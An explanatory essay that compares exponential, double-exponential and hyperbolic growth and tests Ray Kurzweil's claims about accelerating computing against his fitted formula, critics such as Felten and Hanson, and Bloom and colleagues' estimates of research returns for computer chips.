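# Exponential and double-exponential growth in technology, and what constant growth rates predict for the 21st century

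## Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and many measures of technology have done so for decades at a stretch, including the number of transistors on a chip and the amount of data that fits on a disk. Long-run comparisons of computers usually use price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, because it applies to both mechanical calculators and modern chips. A common unit is calculations per second (cps) per $1,000.

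The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the growth rate of computing has itself risen exponentially, which makes the growth double-exponential. It matters whether a long record of exponential improvement supports this further claim, because the two kinds of growth lead to very different forecasts. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 37 times between 2026 and 2100, a gain of about 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the doubling time also halves every 20 years, the gain over the same period is about 52 orders of magnitude.

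### Three formulas from the same start

Write A(t) for the level of some quantity after t years and A₀ for its level at the start. Growth is exponential when the amount added per year is proportional to the level already reached, dA/dt = kA. The solution is

A(t) = A₀ · e^(kt)

The constant k is the relative growth rate, or growth as a share of the current level. The doubling time is constant at ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), uses the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. Its balance doubles in about 70 years, while a quantity that grows by 41% a year doubles in about two years.

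In double-exponential growth the relative growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, so that k(t) = k₀ · e^(gt). Accumulating growth at that rising rate gives

A(t) = A₀ · exp[(k₀/g) · (e^(gt) − 1)]

which is an exponential inside an exponential. Doubling times shrink steadily, yet the formula yields a finite number for every date, however distant. Kurzweil accepts this point: the "Singularity" of the essay is a period of extremely fast change, in which growth rates remain finite.

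Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), sets out the standard version, in which the yearly gain is proportional to a power of the level greater than one: dA/dt = kA^r, with r > 1. The solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t\*)^m, where m = 1/(r − 1)

The formula divides by zero at the date t\*, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord uses "singular growth" for all curves that reach infinity at a finite date. "Hyperbolic" is also used loosely for all of them, though some are not strictly hyperbolas. "Superexponential growth" means any growth faster than exponential, whether or not it reaches infinity.

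In the table below, each curve starts at 1 with a doubling time of two years. The doubling time then halves every 20 years on the double-exponential curve and falls linearly to zero in year 40 on the hyperbolic curve. The figures in brackets are doubling times in years, at the growth rate of that moment.

| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2.0) | 1 (2.0) | 1 (2.0) |
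| 10 | 32 (2.0) | 63 (1.4) | 54 (1.5) |
| 20 | 1,024 (2.0) | 22,000 (1.0) | 14,900 (1.0) |
| 30 | 33,000 (2.0) | 87 million (0.7) | 222 million (0.5) |
| 39 | 741,000 (2.0) | 2.7 trillion (0.52) | 1.6 × 10²² (0.05) |
| 40 | 1.05 million (2.0) | 10.7 trillion (0.5) | infinite (0) |

Exponential growth takes about 40 years to reach a million times the starting level, while double-exponential and hyperbolic growth each take about 25. The hyperbola trails the double exponential for most of that time and overtakes it only between years 26 and 27.

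After ten years the columns differ by at most a factor of two, which the scatter in real measurements can easily hide. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran into this problem in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* when they fitted several growth formulas to the same historical data. The curves lay close together over the observed period but diverged widely beyond it. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence about which formula to extend.

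Doubling times shrink on both of the faster curves, but a curve reaches infinity at a finite date only if its doubling times add up to a finite total. On the hyperbolic curve in the table, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 40 years. On the double-exponential curve, the percentage reduction gets smaller with each doubling. After many doublings, the nth takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum of such terms grows without limit, so the curve has a finite value at every date. The hundredth doubling takes about three months on the double-exponential curve and about five days on the hyperbolic one.

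A rising growth rate does not by itself identify the form of growth. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than any exponential, but it does not reach infinity in finite time. It also eventually falls behind any double exponential, because its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month instead of a fixed percentage.

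### How the curves look on a logarithmic plot

On linear axes all of these curves look much the same, nearly flat for a long time and then very steep. The apparent "knee" of an exponential is an artefact of the scale, and redrawing the chart with a different maximum moves it.

A logarithmic plot removes the problem. Equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The slope of a curve plotted against time is then proportional to the relative growth rate. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, which rises 1.5 orders of magnitude every decade in the table. The double-exponential curve bends upward, with gains of 1.8, 2.5, 3.6 and 5.1 orders of magnitude in successive decades. The hyperbolic curve also bends upward and becomes vertical at t\*.

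*Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) describes a more specific plot for a suspected hyperbola. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal axis shows the time remaining until t\*. A hyperbola of the standard form appears as a straight line, while an exponential appears as a curve, but one has to choose t\* first.

World population is the classic case of upward curvature on a logarithmic plot. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) plots the logarithm of population from the year 0 and shows a strong upward bend up to 1970, when annual growth peaked at an estimated 2.1%. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a simple hyperbola to population and put "doomsday" on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their forecast assumed that growth would keep speeding up, but it has slowed since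 its peak around 1970. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), describes these early fits as infamous warnings against taking a model too literally.

The form of growth also depends on the choice of measure, because taking a logarithm changes it. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and the logarithm of a double exponential is (apart from a constant) an ordinary exponential. Ord gives the example of computer chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. Taking the logarithm of a hyperbola, however, does not remove its singularity, and the result still goes to infinity on the same date.

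### Absolute gains and relative growth

"Progress is accelerating" can mean that either the amount or the percentage added each year is rising. Much of the confusion about double-exponential growth comes from treating these two meanings as the same.

The exponential column of the table gains 0.41 units in its first year and about 307,000 units in its fortieth, but relative growth is 41% in both years. The yearly gain is a fixed share of a level that doubles every two years, so the gain also doubles every two years. The phrase "the rate of progress is growing exponentially" may therefore accurately describe plain exponential growth, if "rate" means units per year. The textbook *Common Sense Mathematics* states the rule that linear growth has a constant absolute change and exponential growth has a constant relative change.

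Kurzweil's essay shows how easily exponential growth can be confused with double-exponential growth. Kurzweil writes that computing took ninety years to reach its first MIPS (a million instructions per second) per $1,000, and that by 2001 it was adding one MIPS per $1,000 every day. A constant growth rate can produce this change. A quantity that doubles every two years gains one unit a day once it passes about 1,050 units, which happens some 20 years after it passes one unit. Kurzweil also reports that the doubling time of computing fell over the twentieth century, which does bear on whether growth was double-exponential.

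The same goes for Kurzweil's warning against the "intuitive linear" habit of projecting recent yearly gains into the future. It is a sound objection to linear forecasts of an exponential process, but it gives no reason to prefer a double exponential to a single one. Choosing between those requires relative growth rates or doubling times from enough periods to distinguish a continuing rise in the growth rate from a single jump.

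### Multiplying and adding exponentials

Most measures of technology are composites, and a composite can grow faster than any of its parts. This is sometimes mistaken for acceleration. When two exponentials multiply, their relative growth rates add:

e^(at) · e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t)

Multiplying two growing exponentials gives another exponential, with a shorter but still constant doubling time. In Kurzweil's account of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip, a chip holds twice as many transistors every 24 months and its circuits also run twice as fast. Computing power therefore quadruples every 24 months, which is a constant doubling time of 12 months. Similarly, if a buyer's budget grows by 20% a year and price-performance by 40%, the computing power that the budget buys grows by 68% every year (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68).

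Training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training an AI model, is such a product. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the speed of the chips grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training runs by 1.53. Their product therefore grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, doubling in a little over six months, although the fastest-growing of the three quantities took about 16 months to double. Epoch AI's direct estimate for training compute is higher, at about 4.2 a year. It attributes the gap to missing data, since the sample of models with a known value differs from one quantity to the next. Among models with all three values, the product grew by 4.3 a year.

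The growth rate of such a product changes only when the growth rate of one of its factors changes. If training runs stopped getting longer while the other two trends continued, annual growth would drop from a factor of 3.6 to about 2.4 and stay there. If a new factor starts to grow halfway through a record, the growth rate rises, producing a single upward kink in the logarithmic plot. In a short, noisy record, such a kink can look like a smooth upward curve.

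Adding exponentials is more deceptive, because the total does accelerate for a while. Suppose an old technology provides 1,000 units of some service and doubles every ten years, while a new one provides one unit and doubles every two. In the first decade the total grows by a factor of 2.0, and the new technology contributes very little. In the following decades the factors are 2.5, 8.1, 26 and 32. The doubling time of the total falls from nearly ten years to two, and the curve bends upward on a logarithmic plot for decades, although each technology grows at a constant rate. This happens because the growth rate of a sum is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their shares, and the faster part's share keeps rising. In this example it passes one half after about 25 years. The acceleration stops once the share is close to 100%, which is the main observable difference from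 a true double exponential.

Hanson applied this idea to all of economic history. World product, the total output of the world economy, seems to have grown faster and faster since prehistory, but Hanson fitted it from two million B.C. onward as a sum of four exponentials, each with a fixed doubling time. The doubling times were 230,000 years for hunting, 860 years for farming, 58 years for a term that became the largest around 1730, and 15 years for industry, which became the largest around 1903. The average error was 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004.

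The fit is good evidence that a sequence of steady trends can produce what looks like continuous acceleration, but weaker evidence for those particular trends. Hanson finds the 58-year term hard to interpret and suspects it only smooths the transition to industry. A variant that combines the terms more flexibly fits about equally well using only three of them, with an error of 1.7%, but it gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15.

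## Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate itself grows exponentially

The case for double-exponential growth in computing began with Kurzweil's chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. He plotted their speed per $1,000 (after inflation) on a logarithmic scale, and the points curved upward instead of forming a straight line. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil recalls expecting a straight line and getting "another exponential".

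A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk hosted at Stanford, describes the curve as "slightly upticking" and notes that its points are the price-performance leaders of their day, with many weaker products below them. The curve's shape therefore depends partly on which machines count as leaders in each period.

Three doubling times are also too few to settle the form of the growth. Suppose they apply to 1930, 1958 and 1995, roughly the middle of each period. If the doubling time fell from three years in 1930 to one year in 1995, it would have been 1.9 years in 1958 under double-exponential growth and 2.1 years under hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil's figure of two years is midway between these, so it doesn't favor either form, even though the hyperbola would reach infinity around 2027 and the double exponential never would. In *The Singularity Is Near*,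 Kurzweil (2005) considers growth laws that reach infinity and rejects them, arguing that matter and energy appear finite and that the record so far matches a double exponential.

### How one technology takes over from another

The 49 machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls each a paradigm, meaning a basic method of solving a problem. Moore's law describes only the fifth, so the trend in price-performance is much older than the chip industry.

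Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, and then levels off as the method nears its limits. Before progress levels off completely, the approaching limits draw research money towards a successor, which usually already has a niche market. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and then replaced tubes in computers. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end in the same way by 2019, and that three-dimensional circuits would become the sixth paradigm.

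If a new paradigm starts its own S-curve whenever an old one flattens, growth can continue past the limits of any single technology. This answers the common objection to long extrapolations that every exponential eventually reaches a limit. It doesn't explain a rising growth rate, however, because S-curves of equal steepness join up into a plain exponential. For the total to bend upward on a logarithmic plot, each new technology has to improve faster than the last. Kurzweil draws the S-curves in his 2005 book this way, each steeper and taller than the one before. He argues that better computers attract more spending, which speeds up the next round of improvement. Both works also express this idea in differential equations.

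### The fitted formula

Kurzweil fitted the twentieth-century data with a formula in which t is the calendar year:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

Differentiating the exponent gives the growth rate for any year, and from that the doubling time:

| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time (years) | Yearly growth at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 | 18% |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 37% |
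| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 | 78% |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 | 189% |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ | 0.35 | 606% |

The relative growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, so it doubles every 57 years. On this curve, computing gains 14.4 orders of magnitude in the twentieth century and 49 in the twenty-first.

The formula agrees reasonably well with Kurzweil's summary of the data. Its average doubling time is 2.8 years for 1910–1950, 2.0 years for 1950–1966 and 1.5 years for 1966–2000, so the "one year" in the summary fits the end of the last period better than the whole of it. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil compares the IBM 7094 he used as a student in 1967 with a notebook computer from 2004 and finds 24 doublings of processing per dollar in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months. The formula gives 26 doublings over the same period.

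A straight line on the logarithmic plot that starts and ends the 20th century at the same levels as Kurzweil's curve has a constant doubling time of 2.1 years. The two are furthest apart in the mid-1950s, when Kurzweil's curve is about 2.2 orders of magnitude lower, so the case for a rising growth rate depends heavily on how slow and expensive mid-century machines were. If both curves continue to 2100, they will be about 35 orders of magnitude apart.

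Kurzweil's forecast depends almost as much on how sharply the curve bends as on whether it bends at all. The constant −11 in the formula controls the sharpness. Replacing it with −20, and adjusting the other numbers to keep the same levels in 1900 and 2000, gives a double exponential with a gentler bend. The
new curve puts the level in 1950 at 10 cps per $1,000 instead of 1.2, a modest difference on a chart that covers more than 14 orders of magnitude. But by 2100 it reaches only 4 × 10³⁷, about 21 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's curve. So even if growth was double-exponential in the twentieth century, there is little reason to trust the formula's values for the late twenty-first.

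### The milestone dates

To turn levels of computing into milestones, the 2001 essay estimates the capacity of a human brain. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. Ten billion brains, the essay's figure for the human race, come to 2 × 10²⁶ cps. Kurzweil then reads four dates off the curve:

| Milestone | Required cps per $1,000 | Date |
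|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10²¹ | 2037 |
| The human race for $1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| The human race for one cent | 2 × 10³¹ | 2059 |

The formula reproduces all four dates. Each milestone requires 100,000 times the price-performance of the one before, and the gaps between them shrink from 14 years to 12 and then 10. The gaps would be equal if the growth rate were constant.

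Kurzweil argues that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly matter, because the curve is so steep that even an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the dates by only a few years. This is correct if the curve holds. The 2005 book lowers the estimate to 10¹⁶ cps, which moves each date by less than a year. It also gives 10¹⁹ cps for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection, and the formula predicts that $1,000 will buy that much computing power in about 2031.

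From 2000 onward, the essay's figures also assume the simple calculations used in neural networks, which Kurzweil expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of a conventional processor. The essay equates this factor with about six years of progress, so without it the first milestone would move to around 2029. Even with such allowances, the curve has been too optimistic so far. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* by Letters from Prometheus, Kurzweil's own data for 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of 10¹⁶ cps per $1,000.

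The milestones concern hardware only. Kurzweil calls enough computing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, traces his 2045 date for the Singularity to the computing capacity that the world produces each year. Kurzweil expects annual production to match the capacity of all living human brains in the early 2030s and to be a billion times greater by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the transformation should wait until production is a billion times greater. Choosing another threshold would change the predicted year even if the growth curve stayed the same.

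### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. It comes from what Kurzweil calls the paradigm-shift rate, the overall pace of technical change, which supposedly doubles about every ten years. The 2005 book distinguishes this from the doubling of price-performance, which takes about one year. The figure doesn't come from the fitted formula, although the two often appear together. Kurzweil's abstract for the essay's 2004 reprint, for example, mentions the 20,000 years and, two sentences later, exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth.

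If the pace of progress in 2000 counts as 1, then t years later it is 2^(t/10). The total for the century is the area under that curve:

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

A rougher method counts all ten years of each decade at the pace reached by the end of that decade. This gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or about 20,500 years.

Other numbers in Kurzweil's writings suggest that he used the rougher method. The essay predicts a century of progress within 25 years, and counting at closing rates gives exactly 100 years: 20 for the first decade, 40 for the second and 40 for the following half-decade. The continuous sum is only 67. Closing rates also make the whole twentieth century worth 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, which is the figure in the 2005 book and in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*. The 2001 essay instead gives 25 years, and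 the continuous sum is 14.

A slightly shorter doubling time removes the discrepancy. In the mailing-list post *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Fehlinger (2000) fitted an ordinary exponential to the claim and found that a pace doubling every 9.6 years yields 19,420 years of progress by 2100. Only 504 of those years of progress come before 2050, and more than half come in the 2090s.

Whether the claim describes exponential or double-exponential growth depends on what a "year of progress" adds. If it adds a fixed amount of something, such as a set number of useful inventions, the claim describes plain exponential growth at about 7% a year, far slower than the growth of computing.

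A year of progress could instead multiply capability by a fixed factor, as when computers become 78% better per dollar. Years of progress are then proportional to the logarithm of capability, and capability grows double-exponentially. On this reading, the fitted formula's 49 orders of magnitude between 2000 and 2100 equal 196 years of progress at the growth rate of 2000, far fewer than 20,000. If the growth rate of computing doubled every ten years, the doubling time of price-performance would fall from 1.2 years in 2000 to about ten hours in 2100.

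The figure of 20,000 years therefore makes sense only as a claim about the amount of progress, and a plain exponential is enough to produce it. Kurzweil adds, in parentheses, that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially. If so, the ten-year doubling time would get shorter and the total would exceed 20,000, but the published figure doesn't include this effect.

### Felten's objection

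If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, every century contains the same number of years of progress, measured at the pace at which that century began, so Kurzweil's claim can be tested against the past. In *Ray Kurzweil*, the blogger Ted Shelton (2002) tries this informally, asking whether the twentieth century contained 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 1900. Shelton finds that too remote to judge and instead compares the decade of the World Wide Web with the decade of the personal computer. The Web seemed the bigger change, so Shelton judged the claim roughly accurate. The comparison supports some acceleration but provides little evidence of its speed.

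Fehlinger was more doubtful. On the fitted exponential, 1960 to 2000 brought 237 years of progress at the 1960 pace. Yet the household robots that Robert Heinlein placed in 1970 in his 1956 novel *The Door into Summer* had still not appeared by 2000. Fehlinger recognised that this may only mean that expectations grow as fast as technology.

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a sharper objection in CITP's *How Much Progress?* in 2002. He calculated that 20,000 years of progress in a century implies growth of about 7% a year, which means progress doubles every ten years. At that rate, humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 B.C. and 1992. Felten concluded that the claim "just can't be right", taking "progress" to mean something like the advancement of knowledge, understanding or well-being.

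The arithmetic is sound, because any quantity that has always grown exponentially adds as much in its latest doubling time as in all the time before. This would be unremarkable for the number of transistors in the world, but it is very hard to believe for human knowledge or well-being, since the decade in question would have to contribute more than writing, agriculture, modern medicine and all earlier science combined.

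*Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk, misstates the claim. It predicts changes in the next hundred years equivalent to "the last 20,000 years", which is far weaker than 20,000 years of change at today's pace. By the same arithmetic, if the pace had always doubled every ten years, the coming decade alone would match the last 20,000 years.

Kurzweil's best reply is that the pace has not always doubled every ten years. The essay says only that it is "currently" doing so. The endnotes of the 2005 book measure the pace of change by how long a new communications technology takes to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the Web 7. Adoption times fell by about 0.6% a year from the telephone to television, 1.0% from television to the personal computer, 2.6% from the personal computer to the mobile phone, and 7.4% from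 the mobile phone to the Web. Only the last rate implies that the pace doubles in about nine years.

Felten's equality does not hold on this measure. Radio took 31 years from 1897 and the Web took 7 years from 1991, so the pace in 1897 was 23% of the pace in 1991. If the pace had doubled every ten years, the figure would have been 0.15%. Even at the 1897 pace, the 94 years in between would have produced at least 21 years of progress at the 1991 pace, more than the roughly 14 years' worth that a ten-year doubling would produce in the decade after 1991.

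Kurzweil's charts of evolutionary and technological milestones also suggest that the growth rate is rising. They plot the time between major events against how long ago the events happened, and the points fall roughly on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. This means the pace of events took far longer to double in the distant past than it does now, contradicting Felten's assumption of a constant doubling time. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether such trends merely connect an arbitrary selection of dots. In response, Kurzweil's 2005 book combines fifteen lists of key events from different sources, which show the same acceleration. Combining the lists removes the quirks of any single one, but not a bias they share, such as a tendency to record recent events in finer detail.

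The reply saves Kurzweil's account of the past but greatly weakens his forecast. If the pace of change used to double much more slowly, then the ten-year doubling behind his figure of 20,000 years of progress is recent, and the only support for it in the adoption data is the comparison between the mobile phone and the Web. If the 7.4% annual decline in adoption time continued for a century, a seven-year adoption time would shrink to about one day. Between radio and the Web, adoption time fell by an average of 1.6% a year, which doubles the pace every 43 years. At that rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 250 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

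## When feedback makes growth accelerate and when it does not

Kurzweil bases his case for double-exponential growth partly on data and partly on a feedback loop that would make growth speed up, in which knowledge improves computers and better computers produce knowledge faster. He sets out this loop as equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. Whether feedback makes growth accelerate depends on how much each gain in knowledge helps to produce the next one, which economists have measured for computer chips.

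### Kurzweil's derivation

In the model, V is the speed of computing per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, with the solution

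W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

The feedback loop by itself therefore produces plain exponential growth. Each gain in knowledge speeds up the next, but only enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

The acceleration comes from outside the loop. Kurzweil adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to both the power of each computer and the resources spent on computing:

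N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

The relative growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, which rises in step with resources. Writing k for c₁c₂c₃/c₄ and c for c₄, the solution is

W = W₀ · exp(k · e^(ct))

This is a double exponential. (W₀ is a constant here, and the starting level is W₀ · e^k.)

The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but solves them incorrectly. Kurzweil derives a formula of the form (a^(bt))^(ct) and calls it a double exponential. Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals a^(bct²). Like the earlier example of growth by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months, this is faster than exponential but not double-exponential. The error doesn't affect the milestone dates, because Kurzweil takes those from the formula fitted to the data, which is a true double exponential.

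In the corrected model, the growth rate is proportional to N, the resources devoted to computing, so the two should rise by the same factor. The growth rate in Kurzweil's fitted formula rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, so resources should have grown only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. They must have grown far more than that, because the appendix gives a figure of about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, and in 1900 the industry consisted of little more than census tabulators. The model has no term for whatever kept most of the extra resources from raising the growth rate.

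### Stronger feedback

Kurzweil also derives double-exponential growth in a way that doesn't require outside resources. He suggests that knowledge has a network effect. If each user of a network with n users gets a benefit proportional to log n, the whole network is worth n · log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², but Kurzweil considers that an overstatement, since the Internet would not become twice as valuable to each user if it doubled in size. Adding the network effect to the first model gives

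dW/dt = W + W ln W

The appendix gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), but that solves the equation without the first W on the right-hand side. The exact solution is still a double exponential, exp(C · e^t − 1), where C depends on the starting level.

The result depends heavily on which network law is used. Metcalfe's law would give dW/dt = W², which makes knowledge, W, grow hyperbolically and reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil shows that this also happens when the rate of growth is an exponential function of knowledge, dW/dt = C^W.

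This last equation is awkward for the model. Kurzweil calls the assumption V = c₁W conservative, because independent innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm each speed up a computer by some factor. But if every unit of knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, V would be proportional to C^W, and the feedback loop would lead to the equation whose solution reaches infinity.

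Kurzweil rejects such equations because matter and energy appear finite. That is a good reason to doubt that knowledge will ever be infinite, but a weaker reason to prefer a double exponential in the meantime, since finite resources would eventually stop that too. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a hyperbolic model to hold all the way to its singularity. A hyperbola could describe growth well over many orders of magnitude before some limit takes over, just as an exponential often describes the early part of an S-curve.

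Ord arrived at the W log W equation independently, by supposing that each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. He considers this kind of growth possible but sensitive to changes in its assumptions. Raising the logarithm to any power above one makes W reach infinity at a finite date, while duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could make growth slower than exponential.

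### The returns parameter

Economists use a more general equation, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dW/dt = c · N^λ · W^φ

Here N is research effort, which grows at a relative rate of n per year. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and if λ is lower, their output less than doubles. The returns parameter φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is 0, existing knowledge has no effect. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, and if it is negative, they make new ones harder because the easy ideas have been used up. Kurzweil's model with growing resources is the case in which λ and φ are both 1.

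Dividing the equation by W gives the relative growth rate, c · N^λ · W^(φ−1). Growing research effort pushes this rate up. If φ is below 1, growing knowledge pulls it down, and the two effects balance when the growth rate equals

λn / (1 − φ)

Growth rates above or below this level move towards it, so long-run growth is exponential, provided research effort keeps growing. At φ = 1, nothing lowers the growth rate, so it rises exponentially for as long as research effort does, and growth is double-exponential. When φ is above 1, growing knowledge raises its own growth rate, and W reaches infinity at a finite date even if research effort stays constant.

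The table below shows one example of each. Research effort doubles every ten years, λ is 1, and W starts at 1 with a doubling time of two years. The figures in brackets are the doubling times at that moment, in years.

| Year | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2.0) | 1 (2.0) | 1 (2.0) |
| 5 | 5.7 (2.0) | 7.9 (1.4) | 14.5 (0.8) |
| 9 | 23 (2.0) | 76 (1.1) | 23,200 (0.14) |
| 10 | 32 (2.0) | 148 (1.0) | infinite (0) |
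| 20 | 1,024 (2.0) | 3.3 million (0.5) | – |
| 30 | 33,000 (2.0) | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ (0.25) | – |

The three formulas are 2^(t/2), exp[5 · (2^(t/10) − 1)] and (2 − 2^(t/10))^(−5). In the first column, research effort grows by 6.9% a year. Dividing that by 1 − 0.8 gives 35%, the rate at which a quantity doubles every two years, so growth is steady at that rate from the start.

Doubling times can also shrink for decades when φ is below 1. Suppose φ is 0.8, as in the first column, but the doubling time starts at 4 years instead of 2. It falls to 3 years after a decade, 2.5 after two decades and 2.25 after three, and then levels off at 2. A record of those thirty years would show a rising growth rate, as Kurzweil's does, even though growth was approaching a constant rate.

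A constant growth rate depends on research effort continuing to grow. In the first column's case, if effort stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four within about 14 years, and to six within about 29.

### Evidence from computer chips

Kurzweil's conclusion thus depends on the assumption that φ equals 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known test of this assumption, defines research productivity as the yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If λ and φ were both 1, this ratio would stay constant, and the growth rate would rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

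For Moore's law, they measure output by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or grew 35% a year with continuous compounding. To measure research effort, they add up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They divide this by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of researchers the money could pay for. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they use patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors.

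By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate of chip density hardly changed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If λ and φ had both been 1, the additional researchers would have cut the doubling time of chip density from two years to about 40 days.

In the same figures, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by 35%, so each 1% gain in density made research about 0.2% less productive. This implies that φ is about 0.8, the value in the first column of the table above. The first two columns are nearly 11 orders of magnitude apart after 30 years, so even the small difference between 0.8 and 1 has a large effect.

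Chips are also an unusually favorable case. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has declined slightly, which implies a φ of about −2.4. Estimates of φ for corn range from about −3.5 to −6.2. For cotton yields, only one of two measures of research gives a φ above 1.

For Moore's law, the estimated fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which firms are included and how much of their spending is counted. The corresponding values of φ range from 0.86 down to 0.61. Setting λ to 0.75 to allow for duplicated work gives a φ of about 0.85.

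A model with φ = 1 fits the data only if λ is close to zero, which would mean that the extra researchers contributed almost nothing. This would not help Kurzweil's argument, because the acceleration in his model comes entirely from growing resources.

Measuring price-performance instead of chip density would not raise φ to 1 either. If a measure grew twice as fast with the same research effort, its φ would be 0.9. A measure that grew even faster would have a φ closer to 1, but still below it as long as a steady growth rate required growing effort.

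### Objections to the estimate

If the records for 1971 are less complete than those for 2014, research effort rose less than the measured increase. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this error by including early leaders that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel accounts for only 0.4% of their total for 1971. Research productivity could have stayed constant only if the 1971 figure left out about 94% of that year's research, which seems very unlikely.

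Bloom and colleagues mention two possible causes of the decline in research productivity. Firms may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position without improving products, and lower public funding for basic research may have made applied research less productive. If either explains much of the decline, the true φ is higher than 0.8, and better research policy could restore some of the lost productivity.

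Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that it takes more researchers than the first did.

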